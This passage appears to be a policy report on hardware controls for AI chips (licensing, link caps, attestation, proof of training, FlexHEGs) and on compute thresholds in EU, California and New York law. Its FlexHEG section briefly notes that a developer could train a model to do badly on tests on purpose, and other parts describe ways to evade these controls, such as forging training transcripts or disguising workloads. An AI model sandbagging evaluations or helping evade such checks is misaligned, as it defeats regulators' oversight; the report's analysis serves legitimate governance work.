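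Offline licensing uses the meter to limit how much work a chip can do. The licence is a small signed file that the operator can carry into a data centre with no internet connection. It states the chip's identity number, a serial number and the amount of work allowed. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer stored in memory nobody can rewrite, then checks that the identity number is its own and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the signature prevents forgery, the identity number prevents one licence from serving many chips, and the serial number prevents reuse. If the licence passes, the chip runs while the meter counts down, and at zero it slows or stops until the operator loads another licence.

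A licence for 10²¹ operations would last the chip in the example about a month, or less than 12 days at full speed. An issuer licensing all 96,000 chips would have to sign about 3,200 licences a day, which a computer can do easily. Choosing the size of the allowance is harder. A small allowance cuts off a stolen chip sooner, but a fault in the issuer's system could then stop honest customers' work within days.

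*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists disabling smuggled chips as a main use of licensing. Unlike timed location checks, licensing would stop even a chip that a smuggler never connected to the internet, once its last allowance ran out. The issuer could also ask for a fresh location check or a record of recent use before each renewal, and CNAS points out that it could require owners to install security updates. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, although a customer who wants support from Intel has much less reason to attack the system than a smuggler does.

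The issuer learns how much work it has authorised, but not what the work was. A customer could use the same licence to design a wind turbine or a warhead. Whoever signs the licence files can also shut down a foreign data centre by not signing, so a buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta may reasonably want to know who the signer is. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice of issuer to policymakers, but note that engineers could design a system in which several parties issue licences jointly.

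### Limits on linking chips

No single chip can hold a large model, so developers spread the model across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slowing the links between chips therefore hampers large-scale training much more than most other work.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. With a fixed set, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod, and they communicate at full speed within the pod but slowly with anything outside it. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks another chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more chips than its cap allows. A regulator can raise or lower the cap with a signed message. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters break down regularly, and a replacement would not belong to the original set.

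If the cap were 1,000 chips, a cluster of that size would perform about 10²⁴ operations a month at the rate in the example, and would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. The owner could still use it to run finished models for customers or to simulate the climate. CNAS therefore presents the limit as a way for the United States to keep selling chips to buyers it doesn't fully trust while denying them the means to train the most advanced models.

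A few compromised chips could undo much of this. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which several permitted clusters each train on part of the data, and a handful of altered chips carry the averaged updates between them. To defeat licensing, by contrast, a smuggler would have to alter every chip. Data can also travel through the ordinary processor that manages each server. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100's direct links carry 900 gigabytes a second and its connection to the wider network carries 128, so this route is about seven times slower. That is a serious handicap, but it might not stop a determined government. Researchers are also getting better at training models across distant data centres with little communication, and each improvement weakens the limit.

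The size of a cluster doesn't reveal what runs on it either. A thousand chips are more than enough to fine-tune a model that someone else has trained, for example to remove its refusals.

### Attesting the software

Attestation can show which program a chip ran. As the program loads, a protected area of the processor called a trusted execution environment computes the program's hash and signs it with a key stored in the hardware. A temporary key then signs any code and data the operator loads later. An auditor who receives the full logs can confirm that the logs match the signed hashes. Petrie and Aarne name Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies building such records of how a developer trained a model.

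A developer could use these records to show a domestic regulator that a training run used the declared data, or that a required safety evaluation took place. An exporter could ask a foreign customer for the same evidence. But the records cover only the work the owner chose to run this way. Unless something else restricts the chip, the owner can run other programs without logging them. Knowing the exact program also does not settle whether it is dangerous, because the same training code can produce a chemistry tutor or a model that advises on nerve agents, depending on the data.

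Auditors also have to read the logs, which takes skilled people a long time and exposes trade secrets. Software can instead guess the type of work from outward signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that accuracy, a data centre handling 10,000 jobs a day would still have about 500 labelled wrongly. The tests also didn't include anyone trying to hide their training. A developer could add pointless calculations to make training look like something else, and no one has systematically measured how accurate the classifiers would then be. They seem accurate enough to help an inspector decide where to look first, but not to support a penalty.

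### Recomputing part of a training run

*SciCheck* (2026) explains why a training run can't be checked the way calculations usually are, by repeating it. Developers start a model with random weights, and two runs that follow the same procedure from different starting weights produce different but equally valid models, so there is no single correct result to compare against. Recording the starting weights helps, but Shavit points out that tiny hardware differences still make repeated runs diverge. Repeating a whole run would also cost as much as the original.

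Shavit's proposal, which later work on verifying training builds on, is to recompute short stretches:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model (checkpoints) saved at intervals.
3. An inspector selects chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks for the transcript that produced each one.
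4. On a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, software retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and tests whether the result falls within a small tolerance of the recorded one.

The inspector learns whether the checks passed without seeing the data or the model. Once the transcript has passed, the trusted cluster can also add up the compute, search the training data for forbidden material, or run capability tests on the finished model. Regulators care about whether the model is dangerous, and this mechanism comes closer than the others to answering that, though the answer is only as reliable as the tests.

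Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip to expose a run, so the largest runs are the easiest to catch. Shavit considers an owner with 100,000 chips, each recording a hash about every ten days. He calculates that a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation within a month of the run's end would require 771 inspections a year if the limit were about 10²⁵ operations, and 60 if it were about 1.3 × 10²⁶. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a hash recorded before a run exceeds the limit doesn't prove a violation.

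The best way to cheat is to forge the transcript. Researchers had already broken earlier schemes for checking transcripts when Shavit wrote, and the paper leaves a provably secure method as an open problem. Checks must also allow for hardware noise. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers fail, and if it is too loose, forgeries pass. *SciCheck*, from November 2026, has developers publish their data, model design and procedure before training and then spot-checks segments of the run, but it still has to balance these two errors. Shavit also recommended such advance commitments, since a forger cannot know which moments the firmware will record. But they fit poorly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and generates much of its data as it trains.

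Governments that don't trust each other's chips could gather evidence outside them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on a data centre's external cables that hashes everything going in or out. An auditor can later choose records at random and have the operator reproduce them in a secure facility. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for missing chips in a data centre. Checking 300 records would probably expose an operator who falsified 1 per cent of all the records, whether there were a million or a trillion. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it would not detect a secret training run whose results stayed inside.

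### The FlexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine most of these functions in one device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea in *Interim Report* (2024), and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a fuller version in three parts. The design puts each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, much smaller chip called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, so it can inspect all the data and instructions that reach the AI chip.

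Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without permission. They sign firmware containing that rule, and the owner installs it. While the AI chip works, the guarantee processor logs the operations and recalculates a random sample of results to check that the chip is doing what its instructions specify. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it could continuously double-check one of the 192 computing units on a recent Nvidia chip with about 1/192 of that chip's power. At the end, it signs a certificate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of certifying that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact count or how the developer trained it. If the governments also want to enforce the rule, the firmware can block a run that breaks it.

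The guarantee processor can't record every operation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that doing so for a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of records each second. Their counting method therefore passes along short summaries, which makes rules that need only a running total much easier to apply than rules about things such as training methods.

The design protects privacy by doing the checks inside the enclosure. Under the 2024 proposal, no information would leave the device unless the owner had reviewed it and agreed. The designs and code would be public, so any government could look for hidden functions and owners could compile the firmware themselves. The device could work in a data centre with no outside connection.

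Control over the rules is more contentious. Each update would need signatures from a set number of authorised parties, perhaps four governments out of six, so no state could impose a rule alone. But the chip would stop working unless its owner installed an update every three months or so, so the signatories could tighten the rules on chips already sold. To guard against abuse, the 2024 report suggests letting owners return at any time to a permanent baseline rule that limits only the size of clusters. That would protect a hospital with 50 chips but do little for a developer who needs 96,000.

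FlexHEGs are mainly intended for international agreements between governments that would not accept each other's inspectors or trust each other's word. Like all these mechanisms, they cannot distinguish between harmless and harmful uses that involve the same computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Certified test results can also mislead, because a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, which is very difficult to detect without access to private details.

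### What the drafters of agreements rely on

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. The table shows how many proposals would use each measure to keep monitored data centres within the rules.

| Measure | Proposals that include it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Challenge inspections (at short notice, on suspicion) | 6 |
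| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Limits on bandwidth or latency between chips | 5 |
| On-chip verification | 4 |
| Off-chip verification, such as network taps | 4 |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Rerunning declared workloads | 3 |
| Offline licensing | 3 |
| Limits on a chip's speed or numerical precision | 2 |

The eight proposals rely on people more than on chips. The table's counts probably overstate the reliance on chips, because one of the proposals, by Scher and Thiergart, is a broad catalogue of options that includes every measure in the table. Without it, only two proposals include offline licensing and only two include rerunning workloads. Aguirre's proposal, the only one without inspectors, depends instead on proof of training, bandwidth limits and kill switches.

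The proposals also differ over whether chips should only supply evidence or also enforce the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines on-chip checks with network taps, partial reruns and whistleblower programmes, but Koopmanschap and Barten found no kill switches, bandwidth limits or licensing in it. That may make the proposal easier for governments to accept, since it would not let a rival switch off their data centres.

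*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and add on-chip mechanisms later to reduce the number of inspections and permit more kinds of safe use. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and allows no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored sites. At the rate in the worked example, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the ban but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. The exemption for small clusters therefore does little to weaken the ban, but enforcing the approval rule on those clusters would depend on other evidence, such as reports from whistleblowers.

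Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could control the data centres they know about, at least by having inspectors cut the power as a last resort. They value meters and workload checks because these would let permitted work continue. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million include chips in China and chips belonging to smaller known companies, but between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A month-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 96,000 chips.

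## Whether on-chip controls can be deployed in practice

Before a government bases a rule on an on-chip control, it needs to know how mature the engineering is and whether the control would withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip. It also needs to know how long the control would take to reach most chips in use, what it would cost, and whether buyers would accept it.

Companies already use similar technology. CNAS points out that hardware in Apple's iPhone keeps unauthorised applications off the phone, and Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns the machines it checks, so its system doesn't have to resist their owner. The iPhone is a closer precedent because Apple restricts a device that somebody else owns. Still, a phone's owner has far less to gain from defeating such controls than a government that wants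 to train a forbidden model.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and consolidated them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The survey rates each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to grade a technology from 1 (a concept) to 9 (a proven product). "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means that the mechanism still needs engineering work but not fundamental research. "Requires R&D" (2 and 3) covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts that there is no clear way to build.

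The top category consists of cloud companies' billing records, power meters, trade statistics, on-site inspections, suspension of a customer's account, export controls, reporting duties, and software that classifies workloads in cooperative data centres. None of these requires a new chip feature. Timed location checks in software and chip registries are near-term, as is attestation that uses the security features of chips already on sale. Usage meters, proof of training, FlexHEGs, hardware licences and off-switches require R&D.

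The ratings are least encouraging for treaty verification. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a verification system, and four of them require R&D. The exceptions are inspections and controls on chipmaking supplies.

Ansari rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative. No chip with such a limit exists, and Ansari found no published analysis of how low the limit would have to be to prevent frontier training while allowing other large-scale computing. Even so, five of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some limit on bandwidth or latency. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The computers that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

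These ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and no panel of experts checked them. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Companies or intelligence agencies may also have made progress that they haven't published. The broad ordering seems reliable, but the line between "near-term" and "requires R&D" is a matter of judgement.

### What has changed since 2024

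In 2024, experts thought that much of the necessary hardware existed but that nobody had secured it against its owner. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues is based on a workshop that August, where researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed the feasibility of these mechanisms and possible attacks on them. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND report by Kulp and colleagues from the same year, examined Nvidia's H100. According to Ansari, the RAND team found that the chip has keys fixed during manufacture, a check that firmware carries a valid signature, and remote attestation. Nvidia designed these features to protect customers who share a cloud, so they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. The report called for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary possesses the chip.

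Nvidia has since made Fleet Intelligence, which it described in December 2025 as an opt-in service, generally available. According to Nvidia's technical description, a program on the customer's server collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to Nvidia. The service compares them with the values expected for the chip's firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg sees this and the company's other new compliance measures as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, according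 to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI count that Koopmanschap and Barten used. That is still a large deployment for a kind of check that was mostly a proposal in 2024.

Even with the requirement, a dishonest owner can switch the program off, leaving a gap in the records for Nvidia or BIS to investigate. Jensen Huang told senators that the company had deployed the tool against smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The public evidence on physical security has hardly changed since RAND's report. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG design or the leading off-switch design, or tested either against physical attack.

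### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

How much physical protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari distinguishes three groups:

- **Commercial firms** that want to avoid licence costs or reporting. They would mostly exploit weaknesses in software, and signed firmware can in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded groups other than states**, working in countries that tolerate them. They could attack selected chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. Ansari doubts that the smallest proposed security circuits leave enough room for defences against such groups.
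- **States** with specialised laboratories. They could probably defeat the protection on any single chip they chose to study.

Even a state would struggle to repeat such work thousands of times. If a laboratory bench needs a week to alter one chip, ten benches could alter 520 a year, and would need about 185 years to alter the 96,000 chips in the earlier example of a month-long run. The estimate holds only if each chip has its own secrets, so that opening one doesn't help with the next. Ansari is more worried about a state interfering with the design or manufacture of the chips, because that could weaken a whole production run at once.

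The FlexHEG designers originally set a much higher standard. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, said it was essential that nobody could bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. The designers expected such a device to remove any need for chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. A later FlexHEG report, quoted by Ansari, accepted that "early versions may need to compromise on security".

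Ansari argues that tamper-evident hardware is enough. Against firms and other private groups, it only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, while against states it has to leave traces that inspectors can find later. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect a country's nuclear facilities and account for the material inside but cannot shut them down.

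Tamper evidence is a more realistic standard, but it requires inspectors to check for broken seals, and the FlexHEG designers hoped to do without inspectors. It therefore suits a treaty whose members accept visits, but does little about a smuggled chip in a building that no inspector knows about.

Its value also depends on how many chips a cheat must alter. If a state altered 10 chips out of 100,000, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a chance of only

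1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

of picking one of them. For a usage meter this hardly matters, because ten chips do very little of the work in a large training run. For a limit on linking chips it matters a great deal, since a handful of altered chips can defeat it.

### How long deployment would take

A software update can reach chips already in use, but it can only use the hardware they have. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia offers attestation, a signed integrity check, through the tool only on the newer two. The RAND team found that the H100 can attest its firmware, so this restriction may be Nvidia's choice rather than a hardware limit.

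Controls that need new circuits take much longer. Ansari relies on *Secure, Governable Chips*, an earlier CNAS report (2024), which estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work started in December 2026, development would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

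By then, governments may find it harder to require on-chip controls. They can require a feature in every advanced chip because only a few companies manufacture such chips, and China is working to end its dependence on those companies. Ansari estimates that this leverage will have eroded by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and about 2036 in the optimistic one. Even the fastest schedule would therefore finish only around the pessimistic date. These dates are very rough. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is "generations behind" in key areas and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs.

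Chips sold before the change would remain outside the scheme. Suppose the world's total AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the control. After t years, the share of computing power without it is

1 / 2ᵗ

or about 6 per cent after four years. That sounds small, but the older chips are still there and still work. The 96,000 chips in the month-long example are less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's count. For a rule with a fixed limit, the number of uncontrolled chips matters more than their share, and that number falls only as chips fail or owners scrap them. A treaty would have to bring the older chips under inspection or buy them up.

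### What became of the FlexHEG prototypes

The 2024 memo includes a forecast that can be used to check how well designers predict these timetables. The designers believed they could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 with a consolidated research effort. They rated the components between readiness levels 2 and 6 and wanted all of them to reach at least level 7.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentary on a forecasting blog, reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute in November 2024, and that developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month. But it also says that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no FlexHEG projects were active when it was written. Ansari's finding that nobody had manufactured the design suggests that the demonstration used existing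 parts rather than a purpose-built chip.

The designers therefore built an early version that fell well short of the complete, secured device the memo described. Four million dollars is very little for chip development, and their forecast assumed a larger and better coordinated effort. The missed date is therefore better evidence about funding than about feasibility. The think tank IFP, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, recommends a publicly backed, open research programme, perhaps modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund the research before passing laws that assume it has succeeded.

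Cost is the least studied of the criteria. Software is cheap. IAPS estimated that a timed location system would cost under $1 million, and Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free. For new hardware, the proposed circuits would take up little space on the chip, but Ansari did not assess their effect on power use, manufacturing complexity or chip area. Nobody has published how much a guarantee processor would slow a chip by inspecting all its data. If it slowed each chip by 2 per cent, the 96,000-chip run would need about 2,000 extra chips, costing about $60 million at $30,000 each.

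### Objections from manufacturers and buyers

Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in control creates a weakness that others will exploit. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches and backdoors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and lists uses of its GPUs, including MRI scanners and air-traffic radar. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let the government read encrypted traffic. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor itself undermined users' confidence.

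The usual reply is that the controls should be kept narrow. CNAS would apply them mainly to the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already cover, which would leave out most of the equipment on Nvidia's list. The Clipper comparison also fits a licensing system much better than a timed location check, because with licensing, a thief who stole the issuer's signing key could authorise smuggled chips, and an attacker who disabled the issuer could stop legitimate ones.

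In its post, Nvidia accepts optional monitoring software that customers control. Fleet Intelligence began that way, and Converge Digest reported Nvidia's assurances that the software has no kill switch and cannot change a GPU's settings. But foreign neoclouds will now have to use it. Nvidia has in effect given up the condition that monitoring be optional, though it still opposes remote shutdown.

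Governments and companies could also abuse these controls. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, that established AI companies could turn the rules against competitors, and that monitoring could expose private or commercially sensitive work. A monitoring tool's purpose could also easily expand. Fleet Intelligence, for example, collects data on power, utilisation and network links, much the same signals that workload classifiers use, so whoever holds the data could try to infer what a customer is computing as well as where.

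Open designs help with this problem. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install, so they can check what data it sends. But Nvidia runs the service that decides whether a chip passes, and the published code does not let a foreign buyer examine that service. The FlexHEG plan to check compliance inside the device would reveal less, if somebody can build it.

China raised the possibility of remote shutdown before Congress had passed any tracking law. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market (Fortune, 2025). In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

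The complaint is poor evidence that a backdoor existed, partly because China wants to promote its own chip industry and so has a reason to cast doubt on Nvidia. But the episode shows that a proposal alone can give a foreign government grounds to question a product. The reaction of permitted buyers in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia matters more for US policy, and there is little public evidence on how many would switch suppliers.

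Exporters could offer these buyers more chips if they choose the controlled version. A proposal on rebuilding.tech for conditional export controls would lower the number of ordinary chips that buyers in less trusted countries could import under a simplified procedure. It would allow more, up to about the original limit of 1,700, if the additional chips had a "High Security" certificate. The proposal relied on the country tiers of a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration dropped that May, but the same offer could work under other rules.

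### Which mechanisms are ready

The table uses Ansari's ratings, except that it moves signed checks of a chip's identity and firmware from "near-term" to "usable now", because Nvidia has put them on general release since the proposals Ansari reviewed were written.

| Mechanism | Main limitation or remaining work |
|---|---|
| **Usable now** | |
| Cloud billing records and account suspension | Do not cover privately owned data centres |
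| Workload classification | Untested against customers who disguise their work |
| Power monitoring | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing |
| On-site inspection | Labour-intensive and not continuous |
| Signed identity and firmware checks | Need newer chips and an owner who keeps the software running |
| **Near-term engineering** | |
| Timed location checks in software | Need a network of servers and trials against dishonest owners |
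| Chip registry | Needs common identifiers and records of resale |
| Limits on cluster size through external network equipment | Need access to the data centre |
| **Needs a development programme** | |
| On-chip usage meters | No working prototype secured against the owner |
| Attestation of a whole training run | Must work across thousands of chips |
| Proof of training | No provably secure method |
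| FlexHEGs | No manufactured design tested against physical attack |
| Hardware licences and off-switches | Need new hardware and protection for the signing keys |
| **Speculative** | |
| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | No prototype, and no agreed procedure if one government fails to respond |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips | No established threshold, and training methods need less and less bandwidth |
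| Remote shutdown across borders | Technically needs R&D, but few importing states would accept it |

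## Which models and modifications a rule covers

Laws in the EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers have extra safety duties. Nobody has yet built a chip usage meter that could measure this compute and is secure against tampering by the chip's owner.

### Why laws count compute

Laws use training compute largely because developers can estimate it in advance, while an evaluation has to wait until there is a model to test. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the EU's threshold for the strictest duties.

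The estimate usually comes from the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, or six operations per parameter for each training token. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, it gives

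6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An auditor can compare the two estimates. With chips that peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent utilisation, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 4.4 million chip-hours. If the developer's cloud bills showed 9 million, the auditor would have good reason to ask what the other roughly 4.6 million were used for.

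The comparison is approximate, and the Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error. A developer could therefore honestly report 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 10²⁵.

Compute also reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A rule that counted only parameters would rank the second model higher, even though it took less compute to train. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

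### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. The Commission ordinarily treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must meet documentation and copyright requirements. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, left the 10²⁵ figure unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

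California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and also counts later training, as Davis Polk explains. The Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

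| Law | Threshold for the strictest model category | Treatment of modified models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified version" |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Later fine-tuning counts towards the total |

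The 70-billion-parameter model is general-purpose under the EU rules, but training it took only 63 per cent of the compute at which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. That is about a sixteenth of the compute needed for the two American laws to apply.

SB 53's phrase "substantially modified version", quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sets no numerical threshold, so a developer that updates its model every month has to judge for itself which updates are substantial. The duty falls only on frontier developers, which National Law Review describes as those that have trained a frontier model or started to. It therefore mainly concerns companies that update their own models.

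It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model counts as a frontier developer. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models do not count as frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but that description doesn't mention fine-tuning. If a small firm fine-tunes a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the resulting model's cumulative total is over the threshold, but it would be odd to say that the firm had trained a frontier model.

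### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

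If the modifier retrains all the parameters, N is the same on both sides and cancels out:

6 × N × D(new) > (6 × N × D(original)) / 3

D(new) > D(original) / 3

The rule then depends only on the amount of data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the line is at 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens, roughly the text of 7,500 full-length books. This takes

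6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which is one five-thousandth of the line. Removing a model's refusals takes much less data than that. The rule therefore misses most fine-tuning, including some of the fine-tuning that a safety regulator would most want to know about.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most companies can build on existing models without heavy regulation. The Commission acknowledged in the guidelines that few modifications would meet the criterion at first, but it expected the number to rise as modifiers used more compute.

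The Commission reasonably argues that the threshold should be a fraction instead of a fixed amount, because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model and a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. But a fraction is only a fair measure of how much training somebody did, not of how dangerous the modified model is. A hospital that trains a model on 6 trillion tokens of harmless medical text exceeds the threshold, while someone who trains it on a few thousand dangerous examples does not.

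If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the lower figure corresponds to about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Customers who modify a model can therefore face a limit 63 times lower if its developer keeps the training compute secret.

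Modifications can also add up. If three firms modify a model one after another, each using 30 per cent of the original training compute, the final version has used 1.9 times as much compute as the original, but on a plain reading of the rule none of the three firms is its provider.

The consequences of crossing the one-third compute threshold depend on the original model. If it is an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider has to document only its own changes and data. If it is a systemic-risk model, the new provider takes on the full duties, including evaluation and notification. Someone who uses 34 per cent of the original compute therefore has all of these duties as a provider, while someone who uses 32 per cent has none.

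The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer of a systemic-risk model must keep assessing it throughout. A customer can therefore have no duty to assess fine-tuning that the developer would have to assess. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission decides case by case who made the change, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

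### More capability from less training compute

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the EU threshold. Companies also keep increasing the size of their training runs, so the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

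The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also exempt capable models that were trained more efficiently.

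Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer uses a large model (the teacher) to produce training data for a smaller one (the student), which can inherit much of the teacher's ability. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data toward the 10²⁵ threshold, including examples the developer discards, but not the computation used to train the teacher.

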